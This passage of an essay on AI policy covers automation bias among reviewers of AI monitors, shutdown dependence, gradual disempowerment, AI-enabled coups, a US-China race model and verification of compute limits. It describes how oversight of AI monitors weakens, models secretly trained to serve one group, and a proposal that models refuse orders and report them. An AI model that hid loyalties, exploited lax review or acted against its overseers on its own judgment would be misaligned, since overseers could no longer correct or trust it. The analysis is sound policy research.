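Oversight can also weaken without anyone deciding to relax it. People who work with a usually reliable machine tend to stop checking it, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right assessment about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 45% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were about 80% and 20%.

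Something similar could happen to people who review an AI monitor's verdicts. Suppose the monitor misses 20% of harmful acts. A reviewer who caught 82% of those would reduce the share missed to 3.6%, but one who caught only 45% would leave it at 11%. The company might still report that a human had reviewed everything. Airports insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans to keep screeners alert and show supervisors who has stopped looking. AI companies could plant harmful acts in the logs for the same purpose, and could require reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the monitor's.

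Reviewers may also lose the skills they need to check AI's work. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who used AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients. Over the next three months, they found them in 22.4% of patients examined without AI. The study was observational, so something else may explain part of the drop. But if the effect is real, it appeared within three months and in trained specialists.

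A second slow failure is that society may come to rely on AI so heavily that nobody dares to switch it off. A regulator that suspended a widely used AI model would deliberately cause an outage like the one in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the 2024 outage cost Fortune 500 companies $5.4 billion.

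Suppose officials fear a harm that would cost $100 billion, and suspending the model would prevent it. If the suspension costs $1 billion, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is above 1%. If the economy comes to depend on the model so much that a suspension costs $20 billion, the chance has to be above 20%. Officials will rarely have evidence that strong in the first hours of an incident. A working off switch could therefore become useless within a few years, unless businesses regularly practise switching to a backup, as hospitals test their emergency generators.

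*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose influence more broadly even if no AI goes rogue. Governments serve people partly because they need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies do so partly because they need workers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people. Institutions that keep people in charge also tend to lose out to competitors that don't. Losses of influence in one area then cause losses in others. For example, companies run mostly by AI could use their profits to lobby for laws that suit them, making it harder for voters to regain control of the economy.

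States that get most of their income from oil are a partial test of this idea, because they don't depend much on taxing their citizens' work. The political scientist Michael Ross (2001) examined 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil wealth was associated with less democratic government. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no such general effect. Norway shows that strong democratic institutions can survive a large oil income. The danger is probably greatest where institutions are weak when the new income arrives.

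A capability ceiling would do little to prevent gradual disempowerment, since AI within the human-level band could by definition do most cognitive jobs. It would, however, slow the change and leave people with some valuable work. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have, so that governments can notice a decline early. Governments would then have to act while voters could still force them to.

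### Obedient AI and concentrated power

Better control of AI increases the danger that someone will use it to seize power, because an AI system that reliably obeys its owner will also obey an owner who wants to do this. Rulers have always needed many other people to cooperate. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to take over in Moscow, but a KGB special forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

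In the earlier example of a coup that needed five commanders, each with a 50% chance of joining, the chance that all five joined was about 3%. If obedient AI replaced three of them, the chance would rise to 25%. If it replaced all five, nobody would be left to refuse. The AI wouldn't have to be more capable than the people it replaced, so limiting AI to human level doesn't remove this danger. Solving rogue behaviour doesn't remove it either, because the AI in this example is obedient.

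*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson et al., Forethought, 2025) identifies three ways AI could help a small group take power. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI loyal to them personally. Someone could train a model to secretly serve a particular person or group while appearing to serve the public. A few people could also have exclusive access to the most capable systems. The paper recommends training AI to refuse to help with coups, auditing models for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the same capabilities.

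Training AI to refuse illegal orders would restore some of the protection that human soldiers and officials provide. But it conflicts with relying mostly on control, since developers would be depending on motives they can't yet confirm. A model that refuses an order because it wrongly thinks the order is illegal is also partly outside its overseers' control. A reasonable compromise would be to let models refuse an order and report it to a court or legislature, but not take any further action.

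Restrictions on AI could concentrate power. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) warned that strict safety rules would leave the best technology to groups rich enough to train models or unscrupulous enough to steal them, and that these groups could become more powerful than any state. It favoured open-source development instead. Altman and Brockman argue that commercial competition helps prevent a concentration of power. This is true, but it also suits their company's interest in continuing to compete. Open models would spread power more widely, but they would also make a capability ceiling almost impossible to enforce.

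Carlsmith is less worried about national regulators, because a regulator can approve a technology without owning it, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does when it certifies aircraft. These roles are harder to separate internationally, because there is no neutral body that rival states would trust. Governments might therefore merge AI development into one joint project, or let the strongest country enforce the rules with AI-assisted military power. Either would give a small group extraordinary power. This danger is especially serious if they try to detect secret research into algorithms, because doing so with high confidence would require surveillance that Carlsmith considers very frightening in itself.

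Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, making their powers expire unless governments renew them, and requiring them to be open about what they do. He also notes that unrestricted AI development can concentrate power, and that slowing down gives societies time to strengthen their checks and balances. Whether a ceiling makes tyranny more likely depends heavily on who enforces it. A treaty that limited chips in every country and left companies separate would be much less likely to lead to tyranny than a single world project.

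### Why a rival state might defect

Carlsmith argues that the United States and China may be in an easier game than the prisoner's dilemma people often assume, in which each does best by racing whatever the other does. In his example, a country faces a 50% risk of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, a 60% risk if its rival does, and a 10% risk if neither rushes.

Suppose a country values a future it leads at 1, a future its rival leads at 0.5, a shared future at 0.75 and extinction at 0. Suppose also that each country has an even chance of winning if both race. The table shows what the first country can expect.

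| | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country waits | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| Country races | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The country does better to wait if its rival waits, because racing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, but it does better to race if its rival races. It should wait if it thinks there is at least a 46% chance that its rival will too. This is a stag hunt, like the bargain between humans and AI, so both countries will race if each assumes that the other will cheat.

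The result also depends on how much the two countries fear each other. At these levels of risk, a country that values a future led by its rival at less than about 0.11 will race even if it is sure its rival will wait. Governments that see a rival's victory as nearly as bad as extinction therefore face a prisoner's dilemma again. A government that doesn't believe in the danger will race in any case.

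In September 2026, President Trump's position was close to that of a government that doesn't believe in the danger. Condon reports that Trump agreed with President Xi to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety, but considered fears of AI overblown. Trump said afterwards that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was well ahead of China and wanted to stay ahead.

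A country with a lead can slow down for a while without falling behind, but Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years and therefore require an agreement with China. The AI Futures Project proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to show that it is serious, then negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that more modest rules, such as outside audits and checks on the location of chips, would do little to weaken the American position in the race.

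Carlsmith gives more weight to what democracies could lose by pausing. An authoritarian rival could use the time to catch up. It might also learn how American models worked, since some of the inspectors who judged their safety might be working for China. Carlsmith thinks many AI safety advocates have been too reluctant to admit this trade-off.

### What verification could change

Verification gives each country evidence of whether the other is keeping an agreement. In the example above, a country that waits while its rival races can expect only 0.20. If inspectors had an 80% chance of catching the rival early enough for the country to join the race on equal terms, the expected value would rise to 0.32. The country should then wait if it thinks there is at least a 15% chance that its rival is honest, down from 46% without inspections. Governments can therefore cooperate with much less trust,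 which is why *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether states can verify it.

The simplest methods are familiar from other industries. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes on-site inspectors at laboratories and data centres who would examine hardware and question employees. It predicts that this would make large secret training runs extremely difficult. It also argues that China would have strong incentives to accept if the United States slowed down first and offered mutual audits, since recklessness by either country would endanger the other.

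It is harder to check what the chips are being used for. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes three methods and recommends that at least one meet a very high standard. Inspectors could account for more than 95% of the chips' computation, wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, or recompute outputs so thoroughly that less than 0.01% of the capacity remained for hidden messages. The analysis found no prototype that met any of these standards.

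An agreement also needs competent regulators within each country. *Local detours on a narrow path* warns that Chinese regulators can lack the independence or power to enforce even national law consistently. But it considers China's civil nuclear industry a useful precedent, because the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects it alongside Chinese bodies that report to Party-led ministries. AI would be harder to inspect than nuclear material, because algorithms and copied weights leave no radioactive traces.

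Even a small number of hidden chips could eventually undo an agreement to pause AI development. Carlsmith calculates that if algorithms kept improving at Epoch AI's older estimated rate, a secret project with a tenth of the computing power of a leader that had paused would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would catch up in about four and a half. If algorithmic efficiency improved 13-fold a year, as fast as AI's costs have recently fallen, they would catch up in about 11 and 22 months. A pause would probably slow algorithmic research too, so catching up would take longer.

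Countries can also expel inspectors. Carlsmith therefore thinks an agreement may need to be backed by the threat of cyberattacks or military strikes on data centres, and suggests that countries could deliberately build approved data centres where others could destroy them. The threat of attack would make cheating less attractive, but a mistaken accusation could start a war between nuclear powers. Carlsmith's best guess is that a large coalition could verify and enforce limits on computation for at least a few years, and perhaps a fair amount longer. He considers secret algorithmic research a serious, potentially fatal obstacle to a pause of several decades.
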